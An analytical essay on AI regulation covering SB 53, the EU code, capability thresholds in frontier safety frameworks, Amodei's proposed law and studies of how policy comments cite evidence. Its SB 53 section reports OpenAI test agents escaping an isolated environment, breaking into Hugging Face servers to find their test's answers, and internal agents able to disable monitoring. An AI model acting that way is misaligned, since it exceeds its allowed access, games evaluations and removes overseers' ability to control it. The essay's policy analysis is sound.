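The European Union's AI Act is binding law. Developers can show that they comply with it by following a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code's safety and security chapter is for the most advanced models. A developer that signs it writes a safety framework and sends it to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, with a report on each model's risks. The developer also reports serious incidents to the office. The public may receive summaries of the framework and model reports, where publishing them would help people assess or reduce the risks.

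Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for reasons that include supplying incorrect or misleading information in answer to an official request. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. The European maximum is much larger than either American state's, but this part of the Act applies to what a company tells the regulator, while the American bans also cover what it tells the public.

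### The first tests of SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the first public accusation followed within weeks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI had treated the model as capable enough to help cause serious cyber harm, and its framework calls for special safeguards for such models. No court has ruled on the allegation.

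In the more serious case, in July, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models when its agents (AI systems that act with little human direction) escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to California's later complaint, as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part over two and a half days. The agents accessed five customers' datasets, and Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to their test.

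A law that seeks evidence should produce some about an event like this. Yet SB 53 did not cover it, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, and Wiener called that a mistake. The law's definition of a critical safety incident explains the gap. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A cyberattack counts if it causes what the law calls catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without injuring anyone, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

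The legislature deliberately narrowed the definition with a late amendment that limited certain categories of incident to those that result in harm. This spares developers from reporting every malfunction, but it leaves out near misses, which are the most useful evidence about a disaster that has not happened.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated OpenAI anyway. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a formal demand for information from the company. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Xinhua, he sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. His complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed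 only 27.

OpenAI disputes the portrayal of it as secretive. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that a company spokesperson said the suit appeared to single OpenAI out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The spokesperson also said that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack. Some of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI's publications, including the company's discovery that agents it used internally could disable monitoring.

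### Paperwork or knowledge

Critics can object that reporting duties will produce paperwork instead of knowledge. A developer picks its own tests, summarises its own results and can satisfy part of the law with a document it would have published anyway, and no outsider has to check the work. The ban on misleading statements may make companies say less, since vague statements are harder to prove false. The $1 million penalty is also at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company the law counts as large.

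Casper and colleagues reply that documents change behaviour when outsiders can examine them and courts can use them. A company that has to describe its safety tests has a reason to run tests it can defend. The Midas Project's accusation gives this some support, because the group could compare OpenAI's conduct with a published commitment that SB 53 had made legally binding.

But the reply works only for documents that someone outside the company can read and challenge, and Casper and colleagues' proposal included independent assessments, which neither state requires. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends SB 53 as a way to ease the evidence dilemma but accepts that California needs stronger outside evaluation and fuller information about serious incidents. Singer was also a lead writer of the California Report, so this concession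 comes from one of the people who proposed the approach.

California's first yearly summary of incidents is due in 2027. The Office of Emergency Services has to remove the names and combine the cases. It will draw on reports of incidents that meet the legal definition, and the Hugging Face attack may well not meet it.

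## The view that test results should trigger action agreed in advance

Under a law such as SB 53, a developer can publish a worrying test result and release the model the same day, provided its own safety framework allows the release. Officials get information, but nobody has to act on it. People who hold the third view want developers and governments to agree in advance which results will require a developer to strengthen its safeguards, delay a release or stop training.

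Developers set out these triggers, called capability thresholds, in published policies known as safety frameworks, which also name the risks they test for and the responses they plan. METR, the group that measured o3's time horizon, introduced the idea in 2023. According to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write such frameworks, and four more joined them later. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025.

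### The case for deciding early

People who disagree about how likely a danger is can still agree on what to do if it appears. Suppose one legislator sees a 5% chance that within three years a model will be able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and another sees an 80% chance. They are unlikely to agree on restricting today's models, but both may accept that nobody should release a model with that ability until strong safeguards are in place. If the safeguards would cost $100 million, their expected cost by the sceptic's estimate is $5 million, a low price for protection in case that estimate is wrong.

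Timing also matters because, by the time a bad result arrives, the developer has spent heavily on the model and a competitor may be about to release its own. The people interpreting the result also work for the company that would lose sales by acting on it. They can always find a reason why the test was misleading, and sometimes the reason will be a good one. A threshold published a year earlier does not stop them, but it lets outsiders see what they are doing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that once a company has stated how much risk it will accept, others can see if it later relaxes that limit.

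A threshold also answers part of Andreessen's complaint about untestable warnings. Whoever writes the rule has to state what a model would need to do to justify costly safeguards. If no model ever does it, the safeguards never apply.

The sceptic still has to accept the cost of testing, because developers must run the tests whether or not any model reaches the threshold. Both legislators also have to trust the same test, which is hard when they disagree about much else.

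### From threat to decision

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the research organisation SaferAI, describe what a complete rule would contain, drawing on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For biological weapons, the steps would run roughly like this:

1. Threat model. The developer describes a path to harm. For example, someone with an undergraduate degree in biology uses the model to make a known pathogen.
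2. Capability threshold. It works out the least ability a model would need for that path to become realistic.
3. Test. Nobody can ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so the developer chooses a substitute, such as questions about laboratory technique, and decides which score corresponds to the threshold.
4. Safety margin. It sets a warning line below that score, in case the test has missed something or the model improves before the next test.
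5. Safeguard. The developer states how well its protections must work once a model reaches the line. They might include filters on dangerous answers and security against theft of the model.
6. Decision. A named person or committee compares the test result with the state of the safeguards. If the safeguards fall short, the developer holds back the model or stops developing it.

Suppose a developer believes that a model scoring 80% on a 200-question test would have reached the threshold. It runs the test every four months, and scores have been rising by 5 points between tests. Better prompting might add 8 points to the score its testers get. With 200 questions, a score of 60% has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points. These three allowances add up to a safety margin of 20 points, so the developer should act when a model scores 60%.

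This calculation is cautious because it assumes that everything goes wrong at once. It will sometimes cause a false alarm. A model that scores 62% may be far below the threshold, and the developer will pay for safeguards or a delay anyway. The 80% figure is the least certain, because someone has to judge what a score on a written test implies about work in a laboratory.

### One threshold in three frameworks

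Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for help with biological weapons. The table gives the operative words that METR collected in December 2025 from version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, version 2 of OpenAI's and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic released a third version in February 2026, so its row shows the earlier wording.

| | Whom the model helps | What the help amounts to | Compared with what |
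|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, "CBRN-3" | People "with basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | The model can "significantly help" them "create/obtain and deploy" weapons | The definition names no baseline |
| OpenAI, "High" | "Novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats | Unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 |
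| Google DeepMind, "CBRN uplift level 1" | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Uplift that results in additional expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. OpenAI's threshold covers only the first two.

These differences could change a decision. Suppose a model can help a biology graduate make a known pathogen but not spread it. The model would reach OpenAI's threshold, which concerns creating the threat, but arguably not Anthropic's, which also mentions deploying the weapon. Google DeepMind would have to estimate the extra expected harm, which depends on how many people would try and how many victims each successful attempt would have. A legislator who hears that a model "crossed the biological threshold" therefore needs to know which company's threshold it crossed.

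OpenAI and Google DeepMind also avoid the problem of the moving baseline, because neither compares a model with its predecessor. But a fixed baseline becomes harder to test against over time, since a trial's control group would have to work without the AI features now built into ordinary search engines.

A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it could "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". It reaches the higher "Critical" level if it presents a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent", which is close to Casado's demand for a new class of risk. OpenAI promises to act earlier than Casado would require, because a model at the High level already needs strong safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level needs them during development too.

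### What the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them and sets thresholds, and reduces them, as well as who is responsible for the decisions. A company scores 0% on a criterion if its framework does not mention it, 25% for partial treatment with sparse detail, 50% for moderate treatment, and so on up to 100%.

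Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, xAI and NVIDIA 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of these frameworks on each criterion would score 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall with known methods.

The ranking matters less than the general pattern. Stelling and colleagues call their criteria aspirational, and they scored companies' documents rather than their conduct. A company could still earn good marks for describing a threshold set too high to catch anything. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. Another assessor, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%, partly because it looked at more than the frameworks.

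The frameworks were weak on analysis and thresholds across the industry. Even a company that combined all the best practices in this area would score only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and none published the probability or severity of the scenarios it had identified. A threshold is supposed to mark the point where risk becomes unacceptable, so a company that has not said how much risk it accepts cannot show that it put the threshold in the right place.

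The frameworks largely lacked independent oversight of safety decisions, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors. It was often unclear who made the final decision or could veto a release. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may work better as internal tools than as a way to hold companies to account.

### Vague thresholds and changing ones

None of the three biological thresholds in the table contains a number. Two honest people could read the same uplift trial and disagree about whether the help was "significant" or "meaningful", and the company employs the person who decides. Microsoft defends this approach in its framework, writing that qualitative thresholds "offer important flexibility" while the understanding of AI risk is still developing. That is a reasonable defence given how immature the tests are, but it leaves companies with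 much of the discretion that a threshold was meant to remove. A company could keep the qualitative wording and still list in advance which tests it will run and what results would change its mind.

Numerical thresholds are easier to check, but companies may find them no harder to abandon. Stelling and colleagues report that Elon Musk's company xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft of its framework and removed them from the final version in August 2025. Its model Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. This does not prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4, but their removal meant that nobody could hold the company to them. The final framework describes quantitative thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize".

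Developers reserve the right to revise their frameworks, usually because they expect to learn more about the risks and about testing. They surely will, and a company that could never correct a badly chosen threshold would have a reason not to publish one. But it is hard to tell whether a revision corrects a mistake or merely weakens a commitment. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification, and they recommend that companies publish a log of changes with reasons. They also found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors. If each company may lower its standards when another does, all of them can end up with lower standards without any single company making a large change.

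### When a developer cannot rule it out

OpenAI's precautionary decision about ChatGPT agent followed a similar one by Anthropic about Claude Opus 4 two months earlier, in May 2025. A safety margin is meant to allow such precaution, because a company that waited for proof of danger would apply its safeguards only after the model was able to do harm.

The objection is that people outside the company then use one phrase for two different findings. "The model reached the threshold" may mean that testers watched novices succeed with its help, or that the tests had become too easy to show that novices would fail. The second finding is more about the tests than the model, yet it sounds just as alarming in a press release or a hearing. Developers could solve most of this problem by using separate labels, such as "demonstrated" and "not ruled out", and policymakers should ask which one applies.

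Precaution can also make a threshold useless. If developers cannot rule out the danger for any new model, every model gets the same safeguards and the test no longer affects the decision. Developers then need a harder test or a higher threshold, but a company that raises its threshold will look as if it is changing the rules to suit itself.

People can agree that a model has reached a threshold and still disagree about what the company must do in response. OpenAI had already decided to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity, and the Midas Project's accusation was about what that decision required of the company. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and "sufficiently" is as open to argument as "meaningful".

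Thresholds also cover only dangers that somebody has thought of. Almost every company scored zero on having a process for finding new kinds of risk. Cohere also excludes some known risks, including AI systems that copy themselves, because it says studies of them are "limited in their methodological maturity". Cohere is applying the argument for waiting from the previous debate to its own tests, but a company cannot improve poor evidence about a danger through its tests if it does not test for that danger.

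Stelling and colleagues list six companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that signed the Seoul commitments but had not published a framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed the commitments.

### Amodei's proposal to put triggers into law

Existing law does little about this. SB 53 requires large developers to describe their thresholds and follow their own frameworks, but lets each developer set the thresholds. The European code calls for measurable levels and leaves the developer to define them.

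Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants governments to have more power. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to slow down, both because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers, though nobody had asked them to attack the company. Amodei thought that more capable agents with similar faults could have caused catastrophic damage. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation. He still considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

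His outline has five principles:

- Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model (one of the most advanced) when they begin to train it or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test frontier models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
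- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
- A "speed limit" would prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement. A much more capable new model might have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help build the next one.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The second and fifth principles come closest to a capability threshold with legal force. In September Amodei suggested either limiting the computing power that companies use to improve capabilities or blocking models that reach a threshold without matching safety and security. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Pacing 2.0* that Amodei now prefers thresholds run by a qualified agency, because they reward a company for making its models safer. Parekh describes the combined effect as close to a licence to train.

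If Congress adopted this, a company could no longer lower a threshold when it became inconvenient, and competitors would face the same rule. Amodei argues that voluntary promises cannot achieve this because "all it takes is the defection of one company" (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). The rule would still be vague, since Amodei would let the government block models that present "an unacceptable risk to the public", and an agency would have to turn that phrase into tests and thresholds. He seems aware of this problem, as he asks for a well-defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

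The waiting period is a different kind of rule because it would apply whatever the tests showed. It would start when a company trains a model with "significantly greater capabilities", to allow time for testing, though it might not gain much. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) applies the proposal to a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by about four months, less than the "extra year or two" Amodei had hoped for in September. The delay was short because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. The result depends on the forecasters' assumptions, but the mechanism seems plausible.

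Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of its own, 14 days, which delays superintelligence by about 37 days in the same model. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate and thinks the companies should stop. Anthropic has also put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no safety incident prompted the delay, and reports that Anthropic will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. The delay may be prudent, but Anthropic chose to begin it and will choose when to end it, rather than following a trigger agreed in advance.

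OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal on the same day. They want shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, and want companies to prove their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. Parekh points out that they don't specify a role for government or a means of enforcement.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan obvious "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to keep out smaller ones. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that assessments and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially a lab with a single family of models, but that the approach "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

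Sacks's economic argument is sound as far as it goes. If testing cost $10 million a year (an invented figure), a company with yearly revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.1% of it on tests, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend half. The weak point he has found in the bargain between the sceptic and the worried legislator is that companies must pay for tests even if no model ever becomes dangerous.

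How far this applies to Amodei's plan depends on whom the law would cover. He writes about frontier models, and most small custom models are not at the frontier. If Congress borrowed the $500 million revenue line from SB 53, the start-up would be exempt, and the smallest company covered would spend at most 2% of its revenue on the same tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that a company that complies with AI legislation should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. These are odd positions for someone seeking protection from competitors and lawsuits. The law could still benefit Anthropic, whatever Amodei intends, because rules can favour large companies by accident.

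Exempting small models would answer much of Sacks's objection, but it would be open to Newsom's complaint about SB 1047, that smaller models may prove just as dangerous. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that people can download and alter until few safeguards remain. A threshold based on ability would cover such a model in principle, but somebody would have to test the model to find out that it had crossed the threshold, and Sacks objects to the cost of testing.

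## How often policy arguments cite published evidence

The three views differ over what governments should do with evidence, but all of them depend on officials seeing it. A legislator waiting for a demonstrated risk has to hear about the demonstration, and compulsory reports achieve little if nobody uses them. There is no record of everything officials read, so researchers instead count the sources cited in submissions to agencies and in documents from legislatures and think tanks.

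*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) counted the evidence in public comments on AI sent to US federal agencies. Before making a rule, an agency generally has to publish a proposal, let anyone comment and consider the comments. Agencies also ask for information before they have a proposal. Each proposal or request has a public file called a docket.

### From 13,698 comments to 2,664

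Tran and colleagues searched the Federal Register, the government's official journal, for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "frontier model". From ten agencies, they chose 40 dockets that closely concerned AI and led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. These dockets had drawn 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, most of them written by individuals. They also removed near-identical letters from organised campaigns, files without readable text, and reports or articles attached to comments, which left 2,664 comments.

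A Google language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then extracted the citations. To check its accuracy, the researchers marked the citations in 101 comments by hand. About 80% to 82% of the passages the model extracted matched one they had marked, and it found 81% to 90% of the marked passages. These errors affect the totals more than the comparisons between groups, as long as the model makes them about equally often for every group. Tran and colleagues break down the accuracy figures only by type of passage, so the figures don't show whether it does.

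The full set came to 26,540 citations. Websites made up 54% of them, research articles 20%, government sources 19% and legal sources 6%.

### Who cites the most

Long comments contain more citations than short ones, so Tran and colleagues compared groups at equal comment length. They used rate ratios, which divide one group's expected citation count by another's. Their statistical model predicts about four citations in a business comment of typical length. The ratio of universities to businesses is 2.40, so the model predicts between nine and ten citations (4 × 2.4) in a university comment of the same length.

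| Commenter | All citations, relative to business | 95% interval | Predicted citations at typical length | Research articles, relative to business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1 | | 4.0 | 1 |
| University | 2.40 | 1.74 to 3.32 | 9.6 | 8.16 |
| Civil society group | 2.32 | 1.83 to 2.95 | 9.3 | 3.39 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 1.29 to 3.59 | 8.6 | 5.57 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 1.33 to 2.08 | 6.7 | 1.13 |
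| Individual | 0.62 | 0.48 to 0.79 | 2.5 | 0.61 |

The differences among universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations are not statistically significant, so the order of those four means little. The gap between them and businesses is much more secure. (For universities' research articles, Tran and colleagues give 7.84 in their text and 8.16 in a chart, which makes no practical difference.)

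The adjustment for length makes a large difference. Under the same model, a comment twice as long contains about 2.4 times as many citations, so a business can match a university's total by writing twice as much. An official who reads whole comments sees the unadjusted totals.

Tran and colleagues tested the theory of information capture, which holds that companies gain control over regulators by overwhelming them with technical material. They found little support for it in the comments. That seems right, although they note that companies also have lobbyists, access to the media and invitations to testify.

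They also write that industry's low citation rate "conflicts deeply" with its calls for evidence-based policy, and like Casper and colleagues, they suspect those calls are a delaying tactic. The citation count doesn't establish this. A company that explains what a reporting rule would cost it is giving evidence that nobody else has, and there may be no publication to cite. Companies may also submit some of their evidence through trade associations, which cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses. The low rate is still a problem for regulators, because an outsider can't check a claim that rests only on a company's own experience.

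More citations may not change a rule. Tran and colleagues could not test for influence on rules, because many of the dockets have not led to regulation. They mention a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, who said they valued comments containing data. They also mention Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that agencies made no change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the places where they cited a comment. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to protect themselves in court.

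### Citing one's own work

More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis cited their own organisation's work at least once. Of the 3,817 self-citations, 38 commenters made 2,093 (54.8%). They averaged about 55 each, while the other commenters averaged about two. The 38 were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. No type of commenter was reliably more prone to self-citation than another.

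Self-citation can be proper. METR, for example, has to cite itself to report the time horizons it measured. But an official who reads several well-sourced comments may mistake them for independent confirmation when they all rely on evidence from the same few organisations.

In Tran and colleagues' study, 15.6% of the research that businesses cited was their own, against 40.3% for universities. The researchers therefore misstate their results when they write that business commenters "most often refer to their own research". Businesses did cite more of their own research before it had passed peer review, at 64.1% of their self-citations compared with 38.5% for universities. This narrower finding comes from only 117 self-citations, and the researchers present it as a question for further study.

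### Preprints, and a figure that changed its meaning

A preprint is a research paper made public before peer review. Tran and colleagues classified 4,451 citations to research by publication status and found that 1,867 (41.9%) were to papers that were still preprints when the comment was submitted. The share ranged from 26.4% for trade associations to 51.0% for civil society groups, but the differences between groups were not significant once the researchers allowed for comment length and the habits of individual organisations. The citations covered 921 different preprints, of which 401 had since appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. More will probably do so, since many are recent.

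Tran and colleagues rightly do not treat peer review as a measure of quality. AI researchers routinely publish preprints first, and a commenter who waited for the journal version might be describing models that nobody uses any more. But a regulator who uses a preprint may be relying on a result that nobody outside the project has checked.

To put the 41.9% in context, Tran and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Simon Suh and Daniene Byrne. They say it found that the citation of preprints "in AI policy documents" rose from 5% in 2015 to 40% in 2024, a rate that "tracks nearly identically" with their own. The 40% very probably describes academic articles, not the government reports and white papers a reader would picture.

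*The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (Suh, Bang and Han, 2025) is a closely related study with the same lead author as Suh and Byrne's, and it covers the same ten years. Suh, Bang and Han searched Web of Science, an index of scholarly publications, for papers from the United States, Europe and South Korea with the keywords "AI" and "policy", and counted those that cited at least one preprint on arXiv, the main preprint server for computer science. They say they did not focus on official policy documents. Across the three regions, their figures add up to 9 of 241 papers in 2015 (4%) and 1,338 of 3,478 in 2024 (38%). These percentages are so close to Suh and Byrne's 5% and 40% that Suh and Byrne almost certainly counted the same kind of paper.

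If so, the comparison treats scholars' articles as policy documents and mixes two units. Suh and colleagues counted the papers that cite any preprint, while Tran and colleagues counted the share of all research citations that are preprints. The match between 40% and 41.9% is therefore a coincidence. For example, if ten papers cite 50 sources each and four of them include a single preprint, 40% of the papers cite a preprint, but preprints are only 4 of the 500 citations, or 0.8%.

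Suh and colleagues' figures are rough, since they give Europe's rate for 2024 as 38.4% in a table and 48.1% in the text. Even so, scholars of AI policy seem to cite preprints unusually often. *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals* (2026) reports that, at the peak in 2021, nearly one in five articles in long-established journals cited at least one preprint. The pooled figure for AI policy papers that year is 38%. The two studies cover different preprint servers and journals, but both measure the share of papers that cite at least one preprint.

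### Honest brokers and issue advocates

Tran and colleagues interpret their results with a typology from Roger Pielke Jr., the political scientist who wrote *The Honest Broker* (2007). In their version, an issue advocate supports a particular policy and offers evidence that narrows the choice towards it. An honest broker offers evidence from several points of view, which widens the range of policies officials might consider. A science arbiter answers factual questions and leaves the choice of policy to others.

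They call civil society groups honest brokers because these groups cite every type of source more often than businesses do and don't favour one type. They place universities and government bodies closer to science arbiters because each mostly cites the kind of material it produces. They describe businesses as issue advocates and call businesses' low citation rate "clear evidence" of this.

Pielke's roles depend on what a commenter argues, but the data contain only what a commenter cites, so citations don't clearly show which role a commenter plays. A campaign group that wants a licensing law could cite court cases, government reports and preprints that all favour licensing. Judged by the range of its sources, it would look like an honest broker, although it is arguing for a single option, as an issue advocate does. A small company might cite nothing and still act as an honest broker by describing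 three ways to write the rule, with the drawbacks of each.

Tran and colleagues partly concede the point. They say their measures show a comment's capacity to broaden the evidence but do not directly measure its author's role, and they suggest that the roles may belong to particular organisations rather than whole sectors. That suggestion fits their data better than the labels do, because 38 commenters account for so much of the self-citation. To assign the roles properly, someone would have to read the comments and record which policies each one discusses and whether it mentions evidence against the policy its author prefers.

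### The two parties cite different research

Comments come from outsiders. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) examines what American policymakers and their allies cite themselves. It covers 49,345 reports and hearing documents from congressional committees and 191,118 documents from 121 think tanks with a clear political leaning. The documents date from 1995 to 2021, so nearly all of them predate the current debate about AI.

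Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled committees. Documents from think tanks on the left were more than five times as likely to cite science as those from think tanks on the right. Both parties cited more science over time.

The two sides also cited different papers, with only 5% to 6% of the papers in the collection cited by both. The overlap is low partly because a paper with a single citation cannot be cited by both parties. To account for this, Furnas and colleagues shuffled the party labels at random, keeping the number of citations to each paper and from each party the same. Chance alone would produce an overlap of 12% to 13%. Among papers that congressional committees cited at least twice, the overlap was 31.1%, compared with 58.7% expected by chance.

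The gap remained when the researchers matched documents with nearly identical titles, so differences in the subjects the parties work on don't seem to fully explain it. One pair came from two think tanks writing about the minimum wage. The left-leaning Urban Institute cited research on how a higher minimum wage affects the distribution of income, while the right-leaning Employment Policies Institute cited almost entirely research on jobs. Together they cited 62 papers, only one of which appeared in both documents. Both sets of papers are relevant, so a legislator who read only one of the documents would miss much of the evidence.

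Furnas and colleagues do not conclude that Republicans use less evidence of every kind, since committees also learn from industry, lobbyists, regulators and the press. A preliminary check did not find that Republican committees relied more on witnesses from outside universities and research. Most American scientists who vote are Democrats, so they may also study questions that interest Democratic politicians, which would give that party more to cite. Democrats also trust scientists more. In a survey of about 3,500 people who work in and around government, 96.0% of Democrats said they at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 63.7% of Republicans.

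A follow-up, *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (Furnas and Wang, 2026), breaks the overlap down by field. In economics, energy and pharmacology, the two sides shared about half as many papers as would be expected by chance. In computer science, they shared only 20% to 25% as many as expected. The data end before ChatGPT, so the low overlap in computer science cannot be a reaction to today's models. The papers that both sides cited tended to be older and were less likely to be preprints. Furnas and Wang suggest this is because agreement follows once evidence has built up. If that pattern holds for AI, where much of the evidence is new and unreviewed, a published test result may take years to persuade both sides. The finding is a correlation, though, and a dramatic enough result might spread faster.

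State legislatures have passed much of the law on AI, and some have asked committees to study AI first. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found in *Regulating AI* that 31 states had set up such a committee and 18 had published a report. They compared the risks in the reports with those in the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue drawn from academic research. The reports focused more on benefits than on risks. They discussed risks briefly and in general terms, and the risks they covered only partly matched those in the research. Migineishvili and colleagues judge the reports by the concerns of their own field, human–computer interaction. A committee may have good reasons to set some of those concerns aside, but vagueness is harder to defend in a report meant to tell legislators what the risks are.

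### Where capability evaluations disappear from the count

Furnas and his co-authors took their documents from Overton, a commercial database that most studies of this kind use. In *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined all 17.5 million documents that Overton held in June 2025 and found that only 7.7% contained a scholarly reference that Overton had detected. Overton defines a policy document as almost anything that a policy-focused body publishes for or by policymakers. Many such documents do not need a bibliography, so the lack of a detected reference does not necessarily mean that evidence is missing. Overton's coverage also varies by country, language, subject and year, which may account for a difference between two countries.

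The way Overton finds references matters more for AI. According to Murat and colleagues, its software picks out text that looks like a reference and searches for it in Crossref, a registry that gives scholarly works permanent identification numbers. It separately looks for references to other policy documents in its own collection. A system card that a developer posts on its website is not in that registry, so Overton would not record a government report's citations of the card unless it happens to hold the card as a policy document.

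Cabral and Salles-Filho (2024), in *Mapping science in artificial intelligence policy development*, used Overton to study AI policy documents from around the world and found that the research they cite comes mostly from high-impact journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. Tran and colleagues searched for preprints directly and found that they made up over two-fifths of the research cited in public comments. Officials may well prefer famous journals, but the difference may also be partly due to how the research was identified. arXiv registers its preprints with an agency other than Crossref, so a search of Crossref could easily miss them.

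Tran and colleagues have no category for capability evaluations, so evaluations would be scattered across their four types of source. A virology benchmark on arXiv would count as a research article, and a test by a federal institute as a government source. A system card on OpenAI's website would fall among the 9,716 links that they could describe only as "other" websites, which make up more than a third of the citations in the study. They also told the language model to ignore documents that a commenter mentions without a link or note. If someone wrote "OpenAI's own tests show that its models are on the cusp of helping novices" without either, the evaluation they relied on would not be counted.

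None of these studies counts how often hearings or bills cite a capability evaluation. Bills probably do so rarely, since the FRONTIER Act begins without any findings and California's SB 53 cites an expert report instead of a test. Counting citations in hearings would be more informative. A useful count would include spoken references as well as formal ones, and would record which model and test the speaker meant, or note that the speaker didn't specify them.

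### Real sources, misused sources and invented ones

A citation count also gives every citation equal weight. Tran and colleagues did not examine the context of each citation or check whether the source supports the commenter's claim. A paper that a commenter cites to criticise it therefore counts the same as one that supports the argument. Gounardes's press release for the RAISE Act would have scored well on this measure, despite the caveats it left out. Catching that kind of omission requires comparing the source with the claim, which takes time or specialised software.

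Some policy documents cite sources that do not exist. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that a federal judge found the US Department of Health and Human Services had based its teenage pregnancy policy on citations to nonexistent work. In *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (2026), Bhattacharya describes five cases in which AI-generated text or citations appeared in official or quasi-official documents and embarrassed governments. These cases don't show how common the problem is, because journalists write about the cases that someone has caught.

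Invented references can also inflate a count. Tran and colleagues identified most government sources by their web address, so a made-up link ending in ".gov" could pass as one. A reader can quickly expose an invented reference by looking for the source. A real paper that does not support the sentence citing it is harder to detect, because the link works and the title looks relevant.

According to Crosscheck, the health department's invented citations appeared exactly where the law required evidence and the department had none. Trying to improve AI policy by requiring officials to cite evidence could lead to the same result.

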